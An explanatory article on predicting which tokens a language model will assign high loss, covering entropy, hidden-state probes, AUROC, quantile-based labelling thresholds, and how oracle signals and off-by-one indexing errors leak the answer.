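# Predicting high-loss tokens in language models: how the labels are set and which signals forecast them

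## Tokens, loss and the tools used to forecast it

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, called a token. If the model gave the actual next token a low probability, its loss at that point is high. Some of these points are foreseeable. After "The capital of France is" a decent model can put nearly all its probability on one word, while after "My sister's name is" any model has to spread it over many names. Research on predicting high-loss tokens measures how well such points can be identified before the next token arrives, using numbers the model has already computed.

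Forecasting high-loss tokens could warn a user where the model is likely to predict poorly. It could also let a model that is cheaper to run handle most of a text and pass the hard tokens to a stronger one, or show a developer which kinds of text the model handles badly. However, high loss means only that the model gave a token low probability, so a true statement can have high loss and a fluent falsehood can have low loss. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) points out that training a model to predict text does nothing to ensure that the text it generates is correct.

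### Tokens and next-token probabilities

A token is a word or part of a word. In English, most tokens are whole words, often including the space before them. Words in other languages are split more. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers becomes 27 tokens. Large models predict each token from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, sometimes 200,000.

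Small experimental models often use bytes as tokens instead. A byte has 256 possible values, and each letter, space or punctuation mark in plain English text takes one byte. *DOWSING*, a public teaching project by the developer daviskeene about forecasting high-loss tokens, uses a very small byte-level model trained on Shakespeare, so its "next token" is the next character.

To get from a context to probabilities, the model first computes one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores, the logits, can be any real numbers. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which makes all the results positive and makes them add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy case with a vocabulary of four words and the context "So long and thanks for":

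| Possible next token | Logit | e to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.44 |
| the | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.33 |
| your | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.15 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

A program can use such a model to generate text or to score existing text. To generate text, it picks a token from the model's distribution, adds it to the context and repeats. To score text, it computes how much probability the model gave to each token. Nearly everything about high-loss tokens concerns scoring.

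The model scores a text one position at a time. It computes probabilities for token 2 from token 1, then for token 3 from tokens 1 and 2, and so on. Its context at each step is the real text so far, even where it rated a different token most likely, so a wrong guess at one position does not corrupt the context for the next. Textbooks call this teacher forcing. It resembles a parlour game that Claude Shannon and others turned into a formal method around 1950, in which a player guesses the next word of a hidden passage, learns the right answer, and then guesses the following word with the correct text in front of them. Because nothing comes before the first token, the model can score it only if a special start marker precedes the text.

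### Token loss

Call the token that really comes next the target token. The token loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

loss = −ln p(target token | the tokens before it)

A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

| Probability of the target token | Token loss | The same in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
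| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 4.32 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 9.97 |

Each tenfold drop in a token's probability adds 2.30 to its loss. For scale, a byte-level model that spread its probability evenly over all 256 values would have a loss of 5.55 at every position.

The last column uses logarithms to base 2, so it gives the loss in bits. Arithmetic coding can use a model's next-token probabilities to compress text, and the length of the compressed file in bits is the sum of the token losses, give or take a small constant. Tokens with higher loss therefore take up more of the file. For example, a token with probability 0.001 takes about ten bits, and one with probability 0.5 takes one. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) concludes that training a model to lower its loss is the same as training it to compress text.

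The losses of successive tokens add up to the loss of the whole sequence, because the model's probability for the sequence is the product of its probabilities for each token given the ones before it. Suppose the text continues "all the", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and then, with "all" now in the context, gives "the" 0.77. The losses are 0.82 and 0.26. Their sum, 1.08, is minus the logarithm of 0.44 × 0.77, the probability of the two-word continuation. Developers train models to lower the average loss per token over very large amounts of text, and they usually report performance as that average or as its exponential, the perplexity. The average doesn't show which tokens have high loss, since two texts can have the same average when one is mildly hard throughout and the other is trivial apart from a few names and numbers.

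A token's loss also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. If one tokenizer keeps a surname whole and another splits it into three pieces, the surname has one loss under the first and three smaller losses under the second. Jurafsky and Martin therefore warn against comparing the perplexities of models with very different tokenizers, and the warning applies even more to the losses of individual tokens. Whether a token counts as high-loss depends on the text, the model and the tokenizer.

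### Entropy

The loss at a position depends on the target token. The shape of the probability distribution does not, and the usual one-number summary of that shape is its entropy:

entropy = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

This is an average of losses. For each token that might come, take the loss the model would have if it did come, and weight it by the probability the model gives it. For the four-word example the possible losses are 0.82, 1.11, 1.90 and 2.53, so the entropy is

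0.44 × 0.82 + 0.33 × 1.11 + 0.15 × 1.90 + 0.08 × 2.53 ≈ 1.21

With four tokens, entropy is highest, at 1.39, when all four are equally likely, and lowest, at 0, when one has all the probability. An entropy of 1.21 therefore means the model spreads probability fairly evenly across the four tokens.

The distribution is sharper one word later. After "So long and thanks for all", Jurafsky and Martin give "the" a probability of 0.77, "your" 0.17, "our" 0.04 and "of" 0.02. If these four words were the whole vocabulary, the entropy would be about 0.71. The first position has higher entropy, so a forecast based on entropy would rate it as riskier. That ranking is right if the text runs "all the", since the losses are 0.82 and 0.26. If the text runs "all of" instead, the second loss is 3.91, several times the first, even though the second position has lower entropy.

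Entropy is the average loss the model would have if someone drew the next token at random from the model's own probabilities. Real text isn't drawn from those probabilities, so how closely entropy tracks the real average loss depends on calibration, which is how well the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Still, entropy is the natural baseline for comparing other signals because it takes almost no compute, needs no training, and is available before the target token is known.

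### Hidden states

A language model calculates its output probabilities in many steps, and the intermediate results can be inspected too. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built as a stack of similar layers, or blocks. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, say the stack usually has 12 to 96 blocks or more.

The calculation at each position starts with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token there (512 numbers in the original 2017 transformer). Each block then adds to this vector twice. First, an attention step adds a weighted sum of vectors computed at other positions, with larger weights for the positions that matter more to the current one. Then a small feedforward network processes the result without using other positions, and its output is added too. Because the blocks add to the vector rather than replace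 it, researchers speak of a residual stream that runs from the bottom of the stack to the top. The vector after a given block is that layer's hidden state at that position. After the last block, a matrix converts the vector into logits, which softmax converts into probabilities.

In the models covered here, attention reaches only backwards, so the hidden state at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t and can legitimately be used for a forecast. A model with 12 blocks and vectors of length 512 computes 6,144 hidden-state values at every position, in addition to the output probabilities. The model computes those probabilities from the final hidden state, so that vector contains, in some form, all the information in them. The earlier layers hold partial results that may not reach the output.

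### The forecasting task

After a model has processed tokens 1 to t of a text, it has computed hidden states in every layer for positions 1 to t and a probability distribution for token t+1. The task is to predict, from these quantities alone, whether the loss on token t+1 will be high.

A token counts as high-loss when its loss is above a stated threshold. Researchers commonly set this threshold at a quantile, so that a chosen share of reference tokens falls below it. The forecast is a single number, such as entropy, that should be larger before high-loss tokens than before ordinary ones.

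A forecaster may use the model's whole distribution for token t+1, but it may not look up the probability of the target token. That lookup requires knowing which token came, and minus the logarithm of that probability is the loss. Signals that require knowing the target token are oracle signals. The hidden state at position t+1 is also off limits, because the model computes it with token t+1 as input. This rule is easy to break by accident, since an indexing error of one position in the code can give the forecaster information about the target token.

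daviskeene puts the research question as a comparison: can hidden states give warning of such tokens better than the confidence of the output alone?

### Probes

A hidden state is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell by eye whether it precedes a hard token. Researchers therefore train a probe, a small classifier that takes the hidden state as input and returns a score. They leave the language model unchanged during this training.

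To build a probe, a researcher typically runs the model over a body of text and stores, for each position, the hidden state of a chosen layer and the loss on the next token. The label is 1 where the loss exceeded the threshold and 0 elsewhere. This requires no human labeling because the text already contains every target token. The researcher then fits a classifier to the pairs of hidden states and labels. The most common choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and maps the sum to the range from 0 to 1. For a hidden state of length 512, that makes 513 adjustable numbers. The fitting procedure adjusts them until the output is close to 1 before high-loss tokens and close to 0 before the rest. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on text not used for fitting, since only those scores count as evidence.

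Researchers keep probes simple because a large network trained on hidden states might compute the difficulty of the next token itself, and its success would then be little evidence about the model under study. If a weighted sum of the hidden state's values is enough to predict the difficulty, the information was already there in an accessible form. A successful probe still establishes only a correlation, since the model may not use the direction in its hidden states that the probe has found.

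A probe is trained on labelled examples of what it forecasts, while entropy is computed without any, and this difference matters for every comparison between them.

### AUROC

The standard measure for comparing signals is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a signal gives a randomly chosen high-loss token a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary token. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the signal gives the ordinary token the higher score more often than not.

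Suppose the entropy was 2.1 and 0.9 before two high-loss tokens, and 1.4, 0.6 and 0.3 before three ordinary ones. Pairing each high-loss token with each ordinary one gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. A pair is correct if the entropy was higher before the high-loss token. The value 2.1 is higher than all three ordinary values, and 0.9 is higher than two of them, so 5 of the 6 pairs are correct and the AUROC is about 0.83. A tie would count as half a correct pair.

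AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling or squaring every entropy would leave the 0.83 unchanged, so entropy can be compared with a probe's output even though the two are on different scales. For the same reason, AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms a user would get. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tokens are high-loss and a signal is about as good as the one above. At some threshold it might catch 70 of the 100 and also flag 180 of the 900 ordinary tokens, so 72% of its 250 alarms would be false. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes. If high-loss tokens were ten times rarer, the AUROC would be the same, but a much larger share of the alarms would be false.

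### Familiar and unfamiliar text

All these measurements depend on the text. In-distribution text is the same kind of text as the training data but not part of it. For a model trained on Shakespeare, this could be scenes that the developer held back from training. Out-of-distribution text differs in kind from the training data, such as Python code or modern prose for the Shakespeare model. A byte-level model accepts every character of such text as valid input, so it still produces hidden states and probabilities and doesn't raise an error.

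Detecting unfamiliar text and forecasting high loss are separate tasks, although both can use the same probes and the same metric, AUROC. Unfamiliar text can contain many easy tokens. A single line repeated fifty times is unlike a play, but a model may predict it easily after a few repetitions. Familiar text also has many high-loss tokens, which occur where a new speaker enters or a sentence takes an unlikely turn. A detector that separates Python from Shakespeare may therefore not help find the high-loss tokens within Shakespeare.

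## How a quantile threshold turns loss into a label

Loss is a continuous number, so forecasting high-loss tokens requires a cut-off for "high". Researchers could choose a fixed value such as 3 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.05. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) More commonly, they choose a share of tokens, such as the fifth with the highest loss, and calculate the cut-off from the data. Either way, the cut-off divides a very lopsided distribution.

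### The distribution of token loss

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) recorded the losses of Pythia models of several sizes on about 10 million tokens of test text. Pythia is a family of openly available language models, and the text came from The Pile, the large mixed collection they were trained on. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. These easy tokens added little to the mean loss, which came mostly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, or about 3.5 to 6.9 nats. The losses did not form two separate groups, so there was no natural cut-off between easy and hard tokens.

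Entropy has a similar distribution. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the reasoning model Qwen3-8B write more than a million tokens answering problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Entropy was below 0.01 at 50.64% of the positions and above 0.672 at only 20%. A cut at the median would have left positions where the model was almost certain on both sides. Researchers who want the hard tokens therefore cut in the upper tail, often at the 80th or 95th percentile.

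A quantile threshold has to be computed from the losses of individual tokens, because models with the same average loss can differ in the skew or variance of those losses, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out.

### Fitting the cut-off

The text used to set the threshold should come from outside the language model's training data. In *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2024) found that average loss over the first 100 positions was lower on texts from a model's training data than on other texts. A threshold set on training text would therefore be too low for new text.

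The procedure then has four steps:

1. Split the text into a training part and a test part by whole documents, or by whole windows (the fixed-length stretches that the model reads at one time). A split token by token would put pieces of the same speech in both parts, and a probe could then do well by recognising the speech.
2. Score both parts with the language model and store one row per position, as for any probe. The "training rows" are the ones later used to train the probe.
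3. Sort the losses of the in-distribution training rows and take the chosen quantile.
4. Freeze that value and use it to label every row, including the test rows and any out-of-distribution rows.

daviskeene likewise fits the loss threshold on in-distribution training rows only.

Suppose the training rows have these ten losses:

0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.1, 1.9, 3.2, 5.8

For the 80th percentile, eight of the ten losses should lie below the cut-off, so any value between 1.9 and 3.2 would do. Linear interpolation, a common default, puts it a fifth of the way across the gap, at 1.9 + 0.2 × (3.2 − 1.9) = 2.16. The tokens with losses of 3.2 and 5.8 get the label 1, so the base rate is 20%. A loss of 2.16 nats corresponds to a probability of about 11.5%, so "high-loss" here covers any token to which the model gave a lower probability than that. The two high-loss tokens account for 9.0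 of the 13.47 nats in the sample, or about two thirds of the total loss.

### The same cut-off on shifted text

Now take five tokens from text of another kind, with losses of 0.3, 1.2, 2.4, 3.9 and 6.1. Three of them are above 2.16, so the base rate rises from 20% to 60%. The definition of a high-loss token has stayed the same, so the rise is a measurement: on this text the model gives most target tokens less than an 11.5% chance. (With so few tokens the measurement is fragile. Had the software taken the midpoint of the gap, 2.55, the token with a loss of 2.4 would have counted as ordinary and the base rate would have been 40%. With thousands of training rows the gap nearly vanishes and the conventions agree.)

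The higher base rate also lowers the share of alarms that are false. The detector in the AUROC example caught 70% of high-loss tokens and flagged 20% of ordinary ones. If it kept those rates on both kinds of text, 53% of its alarms would be false on the familiar text and 16% on the shifted text, even though the detector hadn't improved. Real detectors may not keep their hit rates on shifted text.

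Fitting a new cut-off on the shifted text would hide the rise. The 80th percentile of those five losses is 4.34, so one token in five would be labelled high-loss. Both data sets would then have a base rate of 20% and would seem equally hard for the model. But the label would mean a probability below 11.5% in the original text and below 1.3% in the shifted text.

Fitting the threshold on a mixture has a different defect, because each token's label then depends on the other tokens in the pool. The 80th percentile of all fifteen losses is 3.34. One of the ten familiar tokens and two of the five shifted tokens are above it, so the mixture does show a difference. However, the familiar token with a loss of 3.2 has changed from high-loss to ordinary, although its text, its context and the model are the same. A different amount of shifted text would move the threshold again.

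Refitting the cut-off on in-distribution test rows is less harmful, because the training and test cut-offs will be nearly equal if the test set is large and comes from the same source as the training rows. But refitting still forces the test base rate to be exactly 20%, so the researcher can't check whether the training cut-off carries over to the test set. It also makes each test token's label depend on the other test losses. Refitting is legitimate for finding which tokens are hardest within a given text, but the results don't show whether one text is harder than another.

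### Other rules for drawing the line

A fixed loss value has the same meaning in every data set and for every model that shares a tokenizer. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* uses one to select easy tokens. To study what a small Pythia model had learned, it takes 10,000 tokens that the model predicted correctly with a loss below 0.1 nats, which is a probability above 0.905. But nobody knows in advance how many tokens a fixed value will select. A value that selects a fifth of the tokens for a weak model may select very few for a strong one.

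Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, compared a fixed entropy threshold with a relative one. They scored each worked solution by adding up the entropy of its most uncertain tokens, then trained models on the highest-scoring solutions. One version counted tokens with entropy above 1.6, and the other counted the top 0.5% of tokens in each solution. The relative version gave better results, which they attribute to its adapting to differences in the entropy distribution between models and between solutions. This is evidence about choosing training data, where such adaptation is convenient, but it is a fault when measuring how much harder one text is than another.

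Training methods often compute a new quantile threshold for each batch, the group of tokens a model processes before each update. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) do this in *ESLM* with GPT-2 models of 124 to 774 million parameters. Their algorithm scores every token in the batch by loss or entropy, sets a threshold that selects the top 1 − α share, and updates the model only on those tokens. With α at 0.8, the model learns from the highest-scoring fifth. They report equal or better perplexity with less training computation. A variant adjusts α during training, lowering it to include more tokens when the average score of the selected tokens rises.

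Selecting tokens by loss can give different results from selecting them by entropy. In the earlier example "So long and thanks for all of", the word "of" had a loss of 3.91 at a position with low entropy. Selection by loss could include such a confident mistake, while selection by entropy would skip it. With either method, whether a token is selected depends on the rest of the batch and on how far training has progressed. This is fine when the aim is to use a fixed amount of computation at each step, but it makes selection a poor label for comparing forecasts, because the same token with the same loss can be dropped early in training and selected later.

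*ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to reason about images and text, also recomputes a threshold for each batch. It takes the 95th percentile of token entropy within each generated solution and averages these values over the batch. Where the mean entropy of several consecutive tokens exceeds that average, the training procedure generates extra continuations from that point. Unlike a percentile of the pooled tokens, this average gives a 50-token solution as much weight as a 5,000-token one, so the share of tokens above the threshold can be far from 5%.

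Work that classifies whole texts often sets the threshold separately for each text. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, define low-probability tokens as the bottom fraction of each text, for example 15%. In one test they compared human-written text with text from the model LLaMA3-8B, and scored both with another model, GPT-J. The machine-written tokens were on average 9.69 times as probable as the human ones at low-probability positions, but only 1.38 times as probable at high-probability positions. Discarding the high-probability tokens therefore helped to tell the two kinds of text apart. But under this rule every text has the same share of low-probability tokens, however predictable the text is overall.

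Chang and colleagues wanted to infer whether a text had been in a model's training data. The average loss was misleading because a single token could dominate it, as happened in one text that switched from English to Bulgarian. They therefore count the tokens whose loss falls below a cut-off. Instead of a quantile, they try a constant, the mean loss of the whole text, and the mean loss of the tokens so far. Other methods use a second model. Rho-1, for example, compares each token's loss with a reference model's loss on the same token, an idea related to avoidable loss.

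The simplest rule labels a token by whether the model's top guess was wrong, regardless of the size of the loss. Exact-match benchmarks apply something like this rule to selected words. In *SuperBPE*, for example, Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025) test models on LAMBADA, where the model has to produce the last word of a passage. One of their models got 77.0% right and another 70.6%. The wrong-guess label only partly overlaps with high loss. A target token with a probability above 0.5 is always the top guess, so every wrong guess has a loss of at least 0.69. Above that value, the two labels can disagree in either direction. If the target has a probability of 0.45 and another token has 0.46, the guess is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. When probability is spread over many tokens, the target can be the top guess with a probability of only 0.08, which gives a loss of 2.53.

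The label for the shifted token with a loss of 2.4 depends on which rule is used. This example assumes that the five shifted losses occurred in the order given, and that the model gave some other token a probability of 0.3 where the loss was 2.4.

| Rule | Cut-off in nats | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile of familiar training rows, frozen | 2.16 | high-loss |
| Fixed value (probability below 0.05) | 3.00 | ordinary |
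| 80th percentile of a batch holding all fifteen tokens | 3.34 | ordinary |
| 80th percentile of its own sequence | 4.34 | ordinary |
| Mean of its own sequence | 2.78 | ordinary |
| Mean of the tokens before it in the sequence | 0.75 | high-loss |
| Top guess wrong | none | wrong |

Two experiments described as forecasting "hard tokens" may therefore be predicting different things, so readers can't compare their AUROCs without knowing which labeling rule each one used.

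### What a cut-off costs

Every rule in the table turns a quantity or a ranking into two classes. With a cut-off of 2.16, a token with a loss of 2.15 is ordinary and one with 2.17 is high-loss, although the model gave them probabilities of 0.116 and 0.114. Because token losses have no natural gap, some tokens will always be this close to the cut-off, and a forecaster will classify them correctly or incorrectly mostly by luck.

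The label also hides large differences between losses on the same side of the threshold. Losses of 2.4 and 6.1 get the same label, even though the model gave the first token 40 times the probability of the second. Neither training on these labels nor AUROC rewards a probe for scoring the second token higher than the first. If the size of the error matters, the researcher can train a probe to predict the loss itself, or report a rank correlation between the signal and the loss alongside the AUROC. The two-class label remains popular because it allows simple classifiers and an easily interpreted metric.

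Results also change with the quantile. In the worked example, a cut at the median (0.55 nats) gives base rates of 50% on the familiar text and 80% on the shifted text. At the 80th percentile, the rates are 20% and 60%, and at the 95th (4.63 nats) they are 10% and 20%. So high-loss tokens are 1.6, 3 or 2 times as common on the shifted text, depending on which of these quantiles the researcher chooses.

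The labels also depend on the model, even when the text is fixed. Wang and colleagues marked the fifth of positions with the highest entropy in a set of responses, first according to a base model and then according to the same model after reinforcement learning. The two sets of positions overlapped by 86.67%, so about 13% of the marked positions changed. A better model has a lower 80th-percentile loss, but a fifth of its tokens still count as high-loss. Comparing two models' base rates therefore can't show which one predicts better if each model has its own quantile threshold.

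The tokenizer can have a larger effect. Liu and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters, the same vocabulary size and the same training compute. One used an ordinary tokenizer, and the other used tokens that can span several words, such as "by the way". Their losses per byte of text were almost the same, at 0.7465 and 0.7482 bits. But tokens averaged 4.46 bytes in the first model and 6.09 in the second, so the mean loss per token was roughly 2.3 and 3.2 nats. A fixed cut-off of 3 nats would be above the mean of one model and below the mean of the other. A quantile threshold selects the same share of tokens from each model, but a different number from the same amount of text. The top fifth is about 45,000 tokens per million bytes for the first tokenizer and 33,000 for the second.

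The two models' losses were also distributed differently. After Liu and colleagues divided each token's loss by the tokenizer's average bytes per token, the model with multi-word tokens had fewer very high and very low values. They attribute the shortage of low values to the common words "the", "of" and "to", which are easy to predict and occurred as separate tokens about ten times as often with the ordinary tokenizer. When they left out these three words, the model with multi-word tokens had the lower loss, by 0.02 bits per byte. Easy tokens like these make up much of the lower 80% in a quantile label, so merging them changes which of the remaining tokens fall in the top fifth.

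### How precisely the data fix the cut-off

A fitted quantile is an estimate, and another sample of the same kind of text would give a slightly different one. If the n training tokens were independent, the true share of tokens below a fitted p-quantile would have a standard error of about

√(p(1 − p) / n)

When the 80th percentile is estimated from 1,000 tokens, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. A threshold meant to label 20% of tokens as high-loss would usually label between 17.5% and 22.5% of new text of the same kind. With 100,000 tokens, the standard error is 0.13 points.

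Dividing the error, as a share of tokens, by the density of the loss distribution at the cut-off converts it to nats. The density is the share of tokens per nat around that value. It is low far into the upper tail, so the error in nats is larger there. The table assumes an exponential distribution, a simple skewed curve, with a mean of 1.35 nats, which puts the 80th percentile close to the example's 2.16. Real losses are distributed differently, so the figures indicate only the order of magnitude.

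| Quantile | Cut-off | Standard error, 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80th | 2.17 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 95th | 4.04 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 99th | 6.22 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

These errors are too small because neighbouring tokens are not independent. A difficult passage tends to be difficult for many tokens in a row. Chen and colleagues rely on this in their work on chains of reasoning, where entropy averaged over 4 to 8 consecutive tokens identified the important points better than the entropy of single tokens. Loss also depends on position. Chang and colleagues note that it tends to be lower late in a text, where the model has more context.

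A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough correction. If the tokens come in windows of m tokens, and r is the correlation between the labels of two tokens in the same window, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

If a sample has 10,000 tokens in 100 windows of 100 tokens each, and the correlation between tokens in the same window is only 0.05, the divisor is 5.95 and the sample is equivalent to about 1,700 independent tokens. The standard error of the base rate rises from 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points. The same correction applies to the test set and therefore to the AUROC. It is probably more important there, because a difference between two signals that looks reliable with 10,000 independent tokens may not be with 1,700. Researchers can avoid guessing the correlation by using a bootstrap over windows. They draw whole windows at random with replacement, refit the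 cut-off and recompute the results, and repeat this many times to see how much the results vary.

A careful report states the quantile, its value in nats, and the base rate in each data set. In the worked example, these are the 80th percentile, 2.16 nats, and base rates of 20% on familiar text and 60% on shifted text. Readers need the value in nats to apply the same label to new text, and the base rates to work out how many alarms would be false. The report should also repeat the main comparison at several cut-offs, in case one signal beats another at the 80th percentile but loses to it at the 95th.

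Wang and colleagues do most of this for entropy. They give their cut-off both as the 80th percentile and as 0.672, and they repeat their training experiments with the top 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. The choice made little difference for the smallest of their three models, while the two larger ones did slightly worse with 10% than with 20%. However, they fit the value 0.672 on responses to two years of AIME problems, then used it on the same problems to control how randomly the model picks its tokens. That may be harmless in an experiment on generation, but in a study of high-loss labels it would amount to fitting the cut-off on test rows.

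## Why loss-based labels need the true next token

Once a researcher has frozen the threshold, one number decides whether a token counts as high-loss: the probability the model gave it. For a cut-off of c nats, the label is 1 when

−ln p(target token) > c, or equivalently p(target token) < e^(−c)

Loss therefore ranks every high-loss token above every ordinary one, giving it an AUROC of 1. This would be true even for a model with random weights. Target probability has an AUROC of 0, or 1 if its sign is reversed. daviskeene records loss and target probability for every token but treats them as "oracle diagnostics", not as detectors.

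Machine-learning researchers call this kind of mistake leakage. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) separates direct label leakage, where the label itself is among the inputs, from indirect leakage, where an input is derived from the correct label. Loss and target probability come close to the direct kind, since thresholding either gives the label. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting standard for research that uses machine learning, describes a less obvious case in which a tool for predicting sepsis used antibiotics as an input, although doctors often prescribe them because they already suspect an infection.

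A signal is an oracle signal if computing it requires the target token, even if it scores below 1. Loss is an oracle signal, although under the wrong-guess label it can rank a pair incorrectly, as in the earlier examples of a wrong guess with a loss of 0.80 and a right guess with a loss of 2.53. A second model's loss on the same token is also an oracle signal, even though the two models will often disagree.

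### Loss as a check on the code

The AUROC of loss is a useful test of the pipeline. If it is below 1, either the losses and labels don't belong together, perhaps because the program dropped the first token from one column and not the other, or the data pool two sets with different cut-offs. Suppose the familiar tokens in the worked example keep the cut-off of 2.16, but someone refits the cut-off for the shifted tokens to 4.34. The familiar token with a loss of 3.2 is then high-loss, while the shifted token with a loss of 3.9 is ordinary. Ranking the pooled tokens by loss puts one of the 36 pairs in the wrong order, so the AUROC drops to 0.97.

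This test covers only the losses and the labels. If the hidden states are one row off, loss still scores 1.

The score of 1 should not appear in a results table beside entropy and a probe. Readers would mistake it for the score of a very good detector, or for a ceiling that better detectors could reach. Most contexts allow several next tokens, so no forecast made before the next token is known can rank them all correctly.

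### What is known before the next token

*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) gives the standard alignment, which pairs the hidden state at position t with the loss on token t+1. The table sorts the quantities by whether they are available before token t+1 is known.

| Quantity | When it is available | Use in forecasting the loss on token t+1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at positions 1 to t | before token t+1 | allowed |
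| Distribution for token t+1, and its entropy | before token t+1 | allowed |
| Losses of tokens up to t | before token t+1 | allowed |
| Probability and loss of token t+1 | after token t+1 | oracle signal |
| Whether the top guess was right | after token t+1 | oracle signal |
| Hidden state at position t+1 | after token t+1 | leak |

Preprocessing can also leak later information into a forecast. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which predicts students' results from the logs of learning software, requires researchers to remove all records from after the time of the forecast before they average or transform anything. Dividing each token's entropy by the mean entropy of its window would break this rule, because the mean includes entropies from later positions, which the model computed with the target token in its context.

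### How an off-by-one error leaks the answer

A program usually stores one row per position. Row t should hold the hidden state at t, the entropy of the distribution for token t+1, and the loss on token t+1. It is a mistake to put the loss on token t in row t, because the hidden state at t already depends on token t, the token whose loss the probe is supposed to forecast.

For the text "My sister's name is Philippa", the correct row uses the hidden state after "is". A probe may be able to predict from this state that a name is coming, but not which one. The misaligned row uses the hidden state after "Philippa", which the model computes starting from the vector for a rare name. The probe can then score well just by learning which tokens are rare.

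The same mistake makes entropy look like a worse predictor. Entropy is high after "is" but probably low after "Philippa", where a full stop or a comma is likely. Yet the misaligned labels mark the "Philippa" row as high-loss. The error therefore raises the probe's score relative to the entropy baseline, which looks like strong evidence that hidden states predict loss better than entropy does. The probe's AUROC can still be well below 1, so the score alone may not reveal the error.

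The opposite error pairs the hidden state at t with the loss on token t+2. The probe then has to forecast one token further ahead, which usually lowers its score but doesn't leak any information.

These errors are easier to make because papers number hidden states differently. In *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, hidden state t comes from reading token t. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) describes state t as available before token t is added to the output. Either convention can work, but a programmer who combines code written for both will be off by one.

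Two tests catch most of these problems. In the first, the researcher replaces the token whose loss supplied a row's label, along with everything after it, and runs the model again. Legitimate inputs stay the same apart from rounding error. In the second, the researcher recomputes the loss from the stored distribution and the target token, and compares it with the stored loss.

Shuffling the labels can't replace a check for leaked answers. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes related to token loss and found that shuffled labels and untrained random probes both gave correlations near zero. These controls show that the probing method doesn't produce a signal out of nothing. But shuffling also breaks the link between a leaked answer and its label, so a probe that relied on the leak would also score near zero and pass the control.

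### Losses of tokens already read

The loss on token t is an oracle signal for token t, because computing it requires the true token, but it can legitimately be used to forecast token t+1. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026), an audit of a forecasting benchmark, handles this distinction by giving every label two times, one for when the forecast is due and one for when the answer becomes available. Earlier answers may serve as inputs once they are available. When a model scores existing text, the loss on token t is available as soon as token t arrives, in time for the next forecast. Since hard tokens tend to cluster, the average loss over the last few tokens is a natural baseline alongside entropy.

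Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) apply the idea to whole prompts in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*. They gave seven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters sentences from five data sets of idioms, metaphors and metonymy (using "Washington" for the US government, for example). Each model had to judge whether an expression was literal or figurative. The researchers tried to predict whether its answer would be wrong, using only the model's probabilities over the sentence it had just read.

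They computed four numbers per token: its loss, the entropy before it, a version of the loss with a penalty for spread-out distributions, and a measure of how much the token helped the model predict the following one. They fed the mean and maximum of each over the sentence into a logistic regression or a small neural network. Computing the fourth number for token t requires token t+1, so it can be used once the whole prompt is known, but it would be an oracle signal in a forecast of the loss on token t+1.

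The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. These examples use the neural network:

| Model and data set | Mean top probability only | Four measures over the sentence | Measures focused on the expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, idioms (DICE) | 0.0 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, metaphors (TroFi) | 0.0 | 26.1 | 35.2 |
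| Llama-3.1-8B, metaphors (MOH-X) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, metonymy (ConMeC) | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.8 |

The last row is less impressive than it looks, because if about 98% of a model's answers are wrong, a classifier that flags every answer gets an F1 of 98.9. An F1 of 0 means that the classifier caught no errors at its chosen threshold, which can happen when errors are rare even if its scores rank them fairly well. Mi and colleagues report gains in every model family, but for the smallest models most scores barely changed or fell. The focused measures also need annotations marking the difficult expression, which an ordinary prompt doesn't have. The study is reasonable evidence that prompt losses contain information about later mistakes in some larger models, though AUROCs would have made the strength of that evidence easier to judge.

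### Text the model writes itself

When a model generates text, there is no reference token to compare with its distribution. A program can still compute a loss for the token the model picked, but this loss measures how unlikely that token was under the model's distribution, not how far the model was from a correct answer.

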